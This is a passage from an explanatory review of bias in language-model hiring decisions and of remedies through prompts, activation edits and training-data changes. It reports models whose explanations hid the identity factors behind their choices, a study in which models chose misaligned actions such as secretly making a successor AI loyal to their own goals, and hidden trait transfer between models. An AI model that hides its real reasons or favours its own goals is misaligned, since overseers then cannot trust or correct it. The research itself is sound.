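- a long statement of fairness principles, which warns that a language model may favour one group even with good intentions.

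In the simple setting, the instructions worked, with a gap in interview rates that was close to zero in the commercial models and at most about 2 percentage points in the open ones. The researchers then added the employer's name and text about its culture from its public careers page. Some prompts also included a strict selection rule: more than 200 people had applied, only 10 could be interviewed, and most solid professionals should not be selected.

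With the same anti-bias instructions still in the prompt, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. They consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. In Mistral, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. In the commercial models, it depended on how the details were combined:

| Details in the prompt | Form of the answer | Racial gap in the commercial models |
|---|---|---|
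| None | Yes or no | Close to zero |
| Meta's name and culture text | Yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| Meta's name and culture text | Brief reasoning, then yes or no | Not measurable |
| The same, plus the strict selection rule | Brief reasoning, then yes or no | The gap returned |

Some combinations of model, instruction and setting produced gaps of up to 15 points. The language about diversity on Meta's careers page could have prompted the models to favour some groups, but the gap stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted it. The same preferences also appeared with text from General Motors and the software company Palantir.

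Part of the increase may come from the models becoming stricter. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one. When a model accepts nearly everyone, a preference can produce only a small gap in acceptance rates. A 2-point gap at an 87% acceptance rate corresponds to a preference of about 0.18 in log-odds, which would produce a gap of about 4 points at a 40% acceptance rate. This rough calculation treats all applicants as equally strong, but it suggests that strictness accounts for only about 2 of the 9 points added to Mistral's gap.

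Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in any of the models' explanations. The researchers looked closely at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's identity. One belonged to an IT specialist with a military background. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, Claude wrote that the core skills were transferable and recommended an interview. When the applicant was named Todd Baker, Claude wrote that the same background might not put him in the top tier, and rejected him.

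The bias also appeared when the researchers removed names and added a line about membership of a college's alumni network. The open models favoured applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. College names also signal things other than race, such as prestige, although the researchers chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities.

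### Editing the model instead of instructing it

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's activations, the numbers that represent a text inside the network. The method resembles the one Fein and colleagues used to reduce length bias in reward models. The researchers found directions for race and gender by comparing a model's average activations for each group in the scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues. But instead of removing the part of an activation v that lies along a direction u, they moved it to a neutral midpoint:

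v_new = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u measures how far the activation lies along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages were 2 and 6 (invented figures), b would be 4, and activations at 2.5 and 5.5 would both move to 4. The rest of each activation would stay the same. The researchers made this change for race and gender at every token and in every layer, so the model could no longer tell applicants apart along these directions.

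The edit always brought the gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the directions came from a different set of texts. This suggests that the models had been using race and gender in their decisions, although they were instructed not to and their explanations mentioned neither.

The edit had side effects, which varied by model. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral and 3.7 in the smaller Gemma 3. In the realistic setting, the smaller Gemma 3's acceptance rate also rose from 54% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of this rise. Raising a less favoured group to the level of an equally large favoured one lifts the average by half the gap. Even if race and gender each had a gap of 12 points, raising the less favoured groups would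 add only 12 points. The acceptance rate rose by more than 13, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient in general.

Employers that use a commercial model through its developer's service can't make this edit, because it requires access to the model's internals. They mostly have to rely on prompts or on removing information from CVs.

### An instruction to ignore the name

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested both options in Japanese. They took 60 CVs from an existing collection and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the standard Japanese format. They gave each CV to five models under 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato. The models scored the applicants from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and healthcare, such as finance manager, secretary, doctor and nurse.

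Women scored 0.16 points higher than men on average. The advantage was clear in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but not statistically significant in Llama 3.3 70B. Women also scored 0.14 points higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture, although they hold only about 11% of management posts in Japan. A model that only followed descriptions of Japanese companies would probably have favoured men on that question.

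The researchers then told the models to disregard the applicant's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. The average gap fell only from 0.16 to 0.14, and the change wasn't statistically significant. In their main analysis, they estimated the instruction's effect at −0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to +0.02. Even a reduction of 0.07 would have removed less than half the gap. They tried only one wording, so another might have worked better.

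Software that replaced each name with a placeholder removed nearly the whole gap. Hoffstedde and colleagues present this as evidence that gender affects the scores mainly through the name. However, only the name differed between the two versions in their experiment, so gender could not have affected the scores in any other way. Real CVs contain other clues to gender, such as women's colleges or sports teams, so removing the name may help less in practice.

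Even when the names were removed and the two prompts were identical, the models gave different scores in 17% of comparisons. This random variation should cancel out over many CVs, but it could still decide the outcome for an individual applicant.

The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the CVs that contained it, apparently by triggering the model's safety training or filters.

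### Asking for reasons and appealing to diversity

A general instruction to be fair can widen a gender gap in a model's hiring judgements. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested two additions to a hiring prompt. One asked the model to give a reason for its answer, and the other told it to uphold the company's "values of diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly. The work began as a 2024 master's thesis, so the models are old: three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

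The researchers used 120 CVs and asked the models three separate questions: how qualified the applicant was, whether to hire them, and how much to pay. Across all the models, women were 14% more likely than men to get the job, and the models generally rated them as better qualified. But most of the models offered women less money. The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar with all occupations combined, and the largest gap was 11 cents, for consulting jobs under Mistral.

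Neither addition reduced bias consistently. Asking for reasons mainly reduced the number of applicants the models hired, by 15% to 40%. In five of the six models tested with male and female names, the line about diversity made the difference in hiring between them statistically clearer. In GPT-3.5, the probability of seeing such a difference by chance fell from about 1 in 80 to less than 1 in a billion billion. The 13B version of Llama 2 was up to three times as likely to hire women as men when the prompt included either addition.

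The models may have read the diversity line as a request to favour women, even though it asked for unbiased evaluation. The warning from Tamkin and colleagues is harder to read that way because it forbids discrimination in both directions. But clear wording isn't enough by itself. Karvonen and Marks included that warning among their four instructions and still found large gaps.

### Experiments that point the other way

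Not all systems favour women or Black applicants. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models derived from the base model Mistral 7B. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. They put names at the top of 554 CVs, compared the CVs with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the 10% of CVs most similar to each description.

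White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every comparison between the two.

The racial result depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan wanted the names to reflect the make-up of the US population, so they had chosen White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in Dolma, a large public text collection. When they used White names about as rare as the Black ones, the pattern reversed, with Black names having the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

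This is some of the most direct evidence that an imbalance in training text can affect a hiring result, because the imbalance is how often a name appears. The evidence is still indirect, since Mistral's training data are secret and Dolma is only a substitute. The original choice of names is more realistic, as White applicants in the US tend to have more common names. But the reversal suggests that the models may have favoured names that were common in their training text, regardless of any associations with race.

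Two older chat models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, leaned towards both White applicants and women. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), they chose between names from eight groups, defined by race and gender, for 40 occupations. White women's names were the favourites in 28 occupations for GPT-3.5 and 26 for Llama 3.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, *Nature*, 2025) found an advantage for older men. The researchers had GPT-4o mini write nearly 40,000 CVs, most under a man's or a woman's name, for 54 occupations. The model made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, with 0.9 years less experience. The researchers connect this to their finding that women appear younger than men in about 1.4 million online images and videos, although US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women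 in the workforce.

GPT-4o mini then scored the CVs out of 100. Scores rose with age, by 0.04 points more per year for men than for women, which adds up to 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men. Because the model had written a different CV for each applicant, the scores could reflect real differences between the CVs. The bias is clearer in the CVs themselves, where the model invented less experience for women.

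In most tests with matched CVs, chat models favour women. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite a study by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models favoured women across 70 professions. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, but ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points in Claude 3 Haiku. Models that favoured Black names also tended to favour women's names.

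### What could explain the difference

The results look less contradictory when sorted by the kind of model and the task:

| Study | Kind of model | Task | Who had the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Embedding models | Matching CVs to job descriptions | White and male names |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Chat model | Writing CVs, then scoring them | Older men, but also young women over young men |
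| Keita and colleagues | Chat models | Estimating a salary | Men |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Older chat models | Setting pay | Men, in most models |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Older chat models | Deciding whether to hire | Women, in most models |
| Gao and colleagues | Chat models from 2024 on | Deciding on a callback | Black and female names, or nobody |
| Karvonen and Marks | Chat models from 2024 and 2025 | Deciding on an interview, with realistic details | Black and female applicants |

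Embedding models differ from chatbots in their later training, which teaches them to place related texts close together. The training that Wilson and Caliskan describe has no stage aimed at fair treatment, so no part of it is meant to remove any preference for common or White names left by pretraining. On this reading, the embedding models show roughly what happens without guidelines.

The task also matters. A salary estimate is partly a prediction, and American women in full-time work earned about 84 cents for every dollar men earned in 2024. A model that had learned about this gap might apply it to an individual applicant. Interview decisions have no such statistic to follow, and they look more like the discrimination cases that developers prepare for. This could explain how a model can prefer to hire women and still offer them lower salaries, although none of these studies tested the explanation.

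Keita and colleagues used male and female CVs that also differed in a few descriptive words, and this wording accounts for some of the salary gap they found. When they repeated the test on 300 CVs with identical descriptions for men and women, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior HR expert. Where this effect was detectable, it made up between a third and three fifths of the total gap.

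Post-training is the most common explanation for the preference for women and Black applicants. Tamkin and colleagues guess that the people who rated Claude 2's answers during training may have had different preferences from the typical American voter, or that the model may have learned from examples meant to counter racism and sexism and applied the lesson too widely. Gao and colleagues think racial and gender biases go together because a single part of post-training shifts both.

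The evidence that post-training caused the reversals in commercial products is circumstantial. Newer models also learn from newer text, which may include more corporate writing in favour of diverse hiring, so the preference could come partly from pretraining. The best way to tell is to compare base models with their post-trained versions. The callback gaps that nearly disappeared in *Monocultural Biases* show that post-training can have a large effect, but not that it caused these reversals.

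### How a reversed bias affects the hypothesis

Embedding models and decades of experiments on human employers suggest that the text used to train recent chat models favours White men. If it does, these models don't fit the strong form of the hypothesis. Training with a strong enough reward can reverse a bias, and nothing in the process ensures that it stops at equal treatment. A developer's efforts could therefore have greatly changed hiring decisions and still left them biased.

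The results of Karvonen and Marks don't fit the weak form either, which predicts that the old bias returns when a guideline fails to work. When their anti-bias instructions failed, the models favored Black and female applicants. If post-training caused that preference, then two guidelines conflicted, and the developer's earlier training overrode the employer's written rule.

The evidence does support one part of the hypothesis. Written instructions alone were unreliable in realistic prompts, and the models' explanations did not reveal what had influenced them. An employer who added a fairness rule and read the explanations would have had no reason to suspect a gap of 10 points. It would be a mistake to assume that any hidden bias must be the traditional one, because correcting for that would push the model further in the direction it already leans.

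GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap in a simple test, even though Gao and colleagues gave it no fairness instruction. They suggest that post-training first overcorrected OpenAI's models, then made them neutral as the techniques improved. But their prompt contained only basic facts about each job, with no company culture text or strict selection rule. GPT-4o with anti-bias instructions also looked fair until Karvonen and Marks added those details. GPT-5.4-mini would need the same test before an employer could rely on its result.

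## Does changing the data work better than adding guidelines?

If a model's judgements follow its training text, and guidelines can't correct them, then changing the text should work better. Developers can remove documents from the pretraining corpus, rewrite or rebalance what remains, add documents that show the conduct they want, or fine-tune the model on balanced examples after pretraining. Testing changes to the pretraining data takes a lot of computing. In one set of experiments described below, pretraining a single small model took the equivalent of about 20,000 hours on one high-end AI chip.

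Changing the data can have stronger and longer-lasting effects than adding guidelines. But most of the evidence comes from attempts to keep models from learning about weapons or from misbehaving. The few direct tests on social bias have mixed results.

### Removing documents

A filter scores each document and removes those above a threshold. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used one to keep models with 6.9 billion weights from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest version removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. On a test that didn't show the answer options, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of weapons-related biology, more than ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards could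 withstand.

The main safeguard in that comparison scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, much as the hypothesis would predict for something added after pretraining. Filtered models, however, could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, which the scrambling method prevented.

In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) also filtered training data, removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant drop on harmless tests. Filters can also fail in ways that are hard to foresee. When the researchers used the classifier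 that did best on artificial test documents as a second check on real ones, accuracy on the harmful-knowledge test rose slightly.

These successes may not carry over to bias. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. A preference for male engineers looks more like a tendency. In the invented corpus where 80% of sentences about an engineer refer to a man, no single sentence is objectionable. The imbalance exists only across the whole corpus, so a filter that checks documents one at a time can't detect it. Such a filter could delete openly sexist pages and leave the 80/20 split almost unchanged.

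Finer filters don't solve this problem. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing single tokens suppresses unwanted abilities as effectively as removing whole documents, and does less damage to useful ones. That helps when the unwanted material is distinctive, such as a recipe, but the "he" in sentences about engineers is an ordinary word that doesn't stand out as something to remove.

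### When filtering makes a model worse

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that a model can behave worse if it has read only safe text. They scored web documents from 0 (safest) to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures. After the same safety fine-tuning, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety, and large differences appeared:

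| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents, plus riskier ones rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags on harmful passages and decoding that avoids the tag | 8.4% |

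Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on safe text never learned how to respond to unsafe material. Its training data also covered a narrower range of text, which might explain part of the five-point rise.

The warning tags allow a fairly direct comparison of early and late training. After the mathematics training, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded when the researchers had used the tags in pretraining, compared with about 30% when they had introduced them only during instruction fine-tuning. This is good evidence that early changes last longer, although the model also saw far more tagged text in pretraining. The safety fine-tuning had worked well until further training weakened it, so a late correction can be effective but fragile.

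Steed and colleagues found something similar with social bias. Their toxicity classifier still flagged "gay" as toxic after they deleted every fine-tuning comment that mentioned an identity term.

### Swapping "he" and "she"

Another option is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of sentences with the group changed. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) credits it to Zmigrod and colleagues in 2019. For example:

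- Original: "The engineer said he would check the drawings."
- Added copy: "The engineer said she would check the drawings."

In a corpus with 80 sentences about male engineers and 20 about female ones, adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence gives 100 of each. Adding female copies of just 60 of the male sentences also gives an even split, with 80 of each. An ideal model trained on either corpus would give "he" and "she" equal probabilities after the opening of such a sentence, but it might still treat a male and a female applicant differently.

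*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether swapping pronouns in training data changes a model's gender bias. The researchers took early checkpoints of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and repeated a short stretch of pretraining. They kept the text and its order the same, but in documents that mentioned a job for which the model had shown gender bias, they changed every stereotypical pronoun to the opposite one. They repeated each run three times, because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

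The models then had to work out which of two professions a pronoun referred to. The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank in both models, for jobs associated with men and for jobs associated with women. This is some of the most direct evidence that dataset bias causes model bias, because only the pronouns had changed. But the researchers measured the effect immediately, early in pretraining, and billions of later sentences with the usual pronouns might bring the bias back. Some bias remained, and Nadkarni and colleagues don't claim that these pronouns are its only cause.

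Swapping words is harder for age and religion than for gender. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025), a person checked 100 sentences for each characteristic. Simple swapping handled 40% of the sentences about gender correctly, 23% of those about age and 6% of those about religion. Writers often use "he" or "she" where gender is irrelevant, but they tend to mention someone's religion only when it matters. For example, replacing "Muslims" with "Buddhists" in a sentence about Ramadan makes it false.

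A more careful method used a language model to check grammar and facts. Its decisions were correct 77% of the time for gender, 78% for age and 46% for religion, but it identified few sentences about age or religion that could be safely changed. It reduced the measured imbalance by 63% for gender and by only 6% to 7% for age and religion.

### Does rebalanced text produce a balanced model?

Görge and colleagues fine-tuned three models on their rebalanced text and also on the original text, a control that many earlier studies left out. The control made a large difference to the conclusions. On a test of bias in Reddit-style language, where 0 is ideal, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored −4.75. Fine-tuning on the original text brought the score to −1.16, closer to ideal than the −1.55 reached with the rebalanced text. Without the control, the rebalancing would have looked successful.

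A simpler test showed that the rebalancing itself had an effect. The models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a…" for ten jobs stereotyped as female and ten stereotyped as male. In the table, 0 means an even split between male and female completions, and the word after each score shows which way the completions leaned.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Male-stereotyped jobs | Female-stereotyped jobs |
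|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.290, male | 0.211, female |
| Fine-tuned on the original text | 0.304, male | 0.100, female |
| Fine-tuned on the rebalanced text | 0.026, male | 0.245, female |

The male lean almost disappeared, but the female lean grew slightly, and much more in the two smaller models. The original text had mentioned men about two and a half times as often as women, so the researchers added only female versions of male sentences. That balanced the overall numbers but gave the models no new sentences about male nurses. A corpus that mentions men and women equally often can therefore still teach stereotypes, as the fine-tuning data for OLMo 3 also suggested.

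The rebalanced set had only 18.7 million tokens, far fewer than a pretraining corpus, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, so a larger intervention might have worked better. They recommend starting in pretraining where possible, but they tested only fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether starting earlier would help.

In the best experiment on political bias, Waight and colleagues added Chinese state propaganda to a model's training data, which made its answers more favourable to the government. This shows that adding political text can change a model's verdict, but not how to remove a slant absorbed from a whole corpus. Ceron and colleagues compared political stances in training data with those of models, but didn't change the data.

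### Adding examples of good conduct

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AI behaving badly. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights on different data. Then they gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it went against what the AI's developers or users would want. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action:

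| Pretraining data | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text, yet the good examples had a much larger effect than filtering. The researchers had generated thousands of documents for each article-based scenario, so the 9% partly reflects training on very similar cases. They generated none for the textbook scenarios, so the improvement there shows that the effect extended to new situations.

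Every model then had the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed in a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI. In this experiment, changing the data reduced misaligned choices well below the level that remained after post-training and a written instruction alone. But the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxicity and dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking. Post-training that targeted deception and power-seeking might have closed the gap.

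Two other findings complicate the idea that what a model learns first has the most lasting effect. After post-training, the model that had read extra documents about misaligned AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Adding good examples only at the end, in an extra billion tokens of training, also worked almost as well as including them throughout. Without a system prompt, the rates after post-training were 15.2% and 13.2% respectively. The amount and content of the examples may therefore matter more than how early they come.

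Adding documents can also fail. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote biology papers to contain false information, hoping to reduce their models' knowledge of weapons even further. But training on these papers often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Applying Tice and colleagues' method to hiring would mean adding training documents in which someone compares matched applicants and treats them alike. This could plausibly help, since ordinary text probably contains few such comparisons, but the method's success with scenarios about AI is only indirect evidence that it would work for hiring. The method also lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

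### Overwriting a bias with a small dataset

Fine-tuning on better-balanced examples is much cheaper than changing a pretraining corpus. In an influential early demonstration with image classifiers, *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pretrained one network to tell men from women, which made it rely heavily on gender, and others to recognise features such as hats. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 photographs to recognise one of 11 other features. The pretrained bias carried over for four of the 11 features, on which the gender-focused network produced more biased results than the others.

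Gender bias from the starting network was more likely to carry over when the new feature was strongly correlated with gender, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were few new pictures. The starting network stopped mattering after about 512 new pictures for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Next, the researchers tried to correct the bias by changing the fine-tuning data. In one dataset, women made up only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and the classifier wrongly reported eye bags more often in men, with a false-alarm rate 46 percentage points higher than for women. When the researchers raised the women's share to 30%, the gap fell to 27 points with no loss of overall performance. At 40%, still short of an even split, the gap was 5 points, with a small loss of performance.

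They let every layer of the network change, which may explain why they had more success than Salman and colleagues, who found that retraining only the last layer left some bias in place. Language models can respond similarly. Liu and colleagues trained in a partisan bias, then offset it with supervised fine-tuning on a fairly even mix of Democratic and Republican answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that extra preference data can correct some biases in reward models but overcorrect others.

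But balancing the data in one respect isn't always enough. In the studies of online biographies, including equal numbers of men and women in each occupation barely reduced the bias, because the text still contained other clues to gender. A developer also has to know which bias to correct. Many recent hiring models favour women and Black applicants, probably because of post-training. Adding more text about female engineers to the pretraining corpus wouldn't fix that and might make it worse.

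Fine-tuning on balanced examples changes the training data, but it is also part of post-training. If it works, that is evidence that a bias can be corrected after pretraining, although this doesn't help an employer who can only write a prompt.

### What would a balanced corpus contain?

Anyone who rebalances a corpus has to choose a target. Görge and colleagues aimed for equal representation of each group, but note that their method could use population shares instead. They counted 16,725 mentions of Christianity and 377 of Buddhism in their text. Giving the two religions equal shares would greatly over-represent Buddhism relative to its number of followers, but world population shares might still seem wrong to a developer whose users all live in Thailand.

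Developers rebalancing training data could make half the engineers in the text women, or match women's share of current engineering jobs. Matching current employment makes a model better at guessing an unknown engineer's sex, but it also preserves the association that could affect a hiring decision. It is even less clear what to count for politics. Equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing documents would not guarantee equal quality, and the political centre differs between countries.

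Filtering training data involves similar choices. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies that found cultural biases in content moderation. For example, a blocklist of slurs and sexual terms can also remove pages where gay people discuss their own lives. A larger share of what the model learns about them then comes from what other people write.

### Biases that a filter can't see

Training data can also pass on a trait that nobody would notice by reading it, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) call subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed any numbers with an obvious meaning and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls as well.

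The effect depended on the two models sharing the same starting weights, or nearly so. The numbers seem to carry a pattern particular to the model, not a coded message about owls that any reader could learn. This limits the danger, but developers often use one model to write training data for a closely related one, and a bias could pass between them in text that would get through any filter. Data written by people differ because people don't share a model's weights, though human raters can still pass on their opinions through the answers they prefer.

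### What Article 10 asks

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will soon set requirements for the data used to train and test high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants and grading students. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Companies must also examine it for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

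These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law amending the Act took effect that July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It also gives companies a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This matters because a company can't easily check whether its system treats ethnic groups equally without knowing who belongs to which group.

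Article 10 doesn't define a balanced dataset, and Görge and colleagues complain that standards and codes of practice give little concrete guidance for text. Article 10 may also be hard to apply to systems built on another company's language model. A firm that sells a CV screener can inspect the examples it used for fine-tuning, but usually not the model's pretraining corpus. Cleaning the fine-tuning examples may leave the model's earlier biases in place, so the firm would also need to test the screener's decisions.

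## Why is the claim hard to test?

To test whether biases in training data still affect a model's judgements after it has been given guidelines, researchers need to know how the training text was skewed, what the developer did about it, and how the model judges people afterwards. Most researchers can't inspect the training text. With a commercial model, outsiders can observe only the judgements, and even those are hard to measure well.

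### Secret data and costly comparisons

Researchers can study open models instead, but few are open enough for this test. Ceron and colleagues wanted model families with separate training data, which ruled out many candidates. OLMo 3, for example, shares seven datasets with SmolLM3, another open model. Of the three families they chose, only OLMo 3 came with its post-training data and saved versions from each training stage, so their evidence on how political stances change during training comes from that family alone.

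Even with a fully open model, researchers need a second copy trained without an imbalance in the data to show that the imbalance caused a bias, and pretraining that copy is expensive. Some instead add a little pretraining on chosen text, as Waight and colleagues did with state media. Others compare existing models, but these also differ in design, size and post-training. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, tested 30 models from four families, but drew conclusions about instruction training only from pairs built on the same base model. They report differences between companies' models without attributing them to a cause.

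Post-training data can also have slants that the pretraining data lack. OLMo 3's pretraining and fine-tuning data showed only a weak stance on law and order, while its preference data showed a stronger one. Someone who knew only the pretraining data could look in the wrong place for the source of a model's opinion. The finished model's stance on law and order was weak, so a slant in post-training data doesn't always carry through to the model either.

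### Labels that writers usually leave out

In a template test, researchers write a sentence with a blank, fill it with the names of different groups, and compare the model's answers. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*. They had a range of older open models classify sentences such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons" as positive, neutral or negative. Many of the models wrongly classified sentences about White people as negative more often than sentences about most other groups, which, taken at face value, would mean that those models were prejudiced against White people.

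Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt this. Writers in English often mention a person's race only when the person isn't White, a habit linguists call markedness. "White cartoonist" is therefore rare in training text, and the models may be reacting to the odd wording. The researchers found similar irregularities in tests of gender and sexual orientation, for other groups that usually go unstated. Confirming the explanation would probably require pretraining a model from scratch on text that labels every group consistently, which they left for future work because of the cost.

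If they are right, the same problem could affect other experiments. In the study by Tamkin and colleagues, Claude 2 favoured non-white people more strongly when the prompt stated race outright, and the unusual label "white" might partly explain this. Researchers could check this by adding a version with no label and comparing "a CEO" with "a White CEO", although readers and models may make different assumptions about who an unlabelled CEO is.

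### Refusals and forced choices

Jeong and colleagues used two benchmarks that treat refusals differently. In BBQ, each question has a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped answer and "unknown", and "unknown" is correct when the text gives no clue. The bias score for those unclear questions works out as

bias = (S − A) / N

where S is the number of stereotyped answers, A is the number of anti-stereotyped answers and N is the number of questions. Suppose a base model gives 50 stereotyped answers, 40 anti-stereotyped ones and 10 "unknowns", for a score of 0.10. After instruction training it gives 35, 15 and 50. It now gets five times as many questions right, but its bias score has doubled to 0.20.

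Something similar happened with Llama 3.2 3B. Instruction training replaced many of its answers with "unknown", but removed more anti-stereotyped answers than stereotyped ones. Its average score rose from 12.0 to 15.7, on a scale where 100 is completely stereotyped, while the score for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.6 to 1.4. Whether instruction training made the smaller model fairer depends on the measure used.

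The other benchmark, UnQover, offers only two answers, one for each group. With this format, stereotyped preferences reappeared, especially in small models. GPT-4o mini often chose "unknown" on BBQ but leaned towards women on UnQover. Jeong and colleagues conclude that refusing to answer hides bias without removing it. They also found that the models' internal activity was very similar before and after instruction training, with similarity scores above 0.94 out of 1. But a small internal change can still reverse a choice.

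Forcing a model to choose can also produce a preference that wouldn't otherwise appear. An earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it preferred some countries to others. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time. This wasn't an exact replication, because they used a simpler calculation than the original study.

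By Jeong and colleagues' argument, the neutral answers would be a cover for bias, while Khan and colleagues treat the forced answers as a product of the question. The results fit both readings. For an audit, the more relevant format is the one that resembles the model's actual job. An employer with ten interview slots has to choose between applicants, so a forced choice is realistic in hiring. Few people need a chatbot to rank nationalities by the value of their lives, and "no preference" is a good answer to that question.

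### Small changes to the question

Khan and colleagues also gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for the option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between people in 15 countries. A researcher could therefore report that a model shares one country's values when the match was caused by the order of the options.

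Ratings of applicants were also unstable. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated which letter they preferred. The researchers tested 100 pairs for each of six values. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the preference on three of the six values. Asking the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also significantly changed the preference on three values, but a different set of three.

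Khan and colleagues ran most of these tests at a temperature of zero, which may have exaggerated the shifts, because a slight change of wording can then flip an answer completely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. If a model's probability of answering "yes" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of questions, a temperature of zero triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

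### Models that recognise a test

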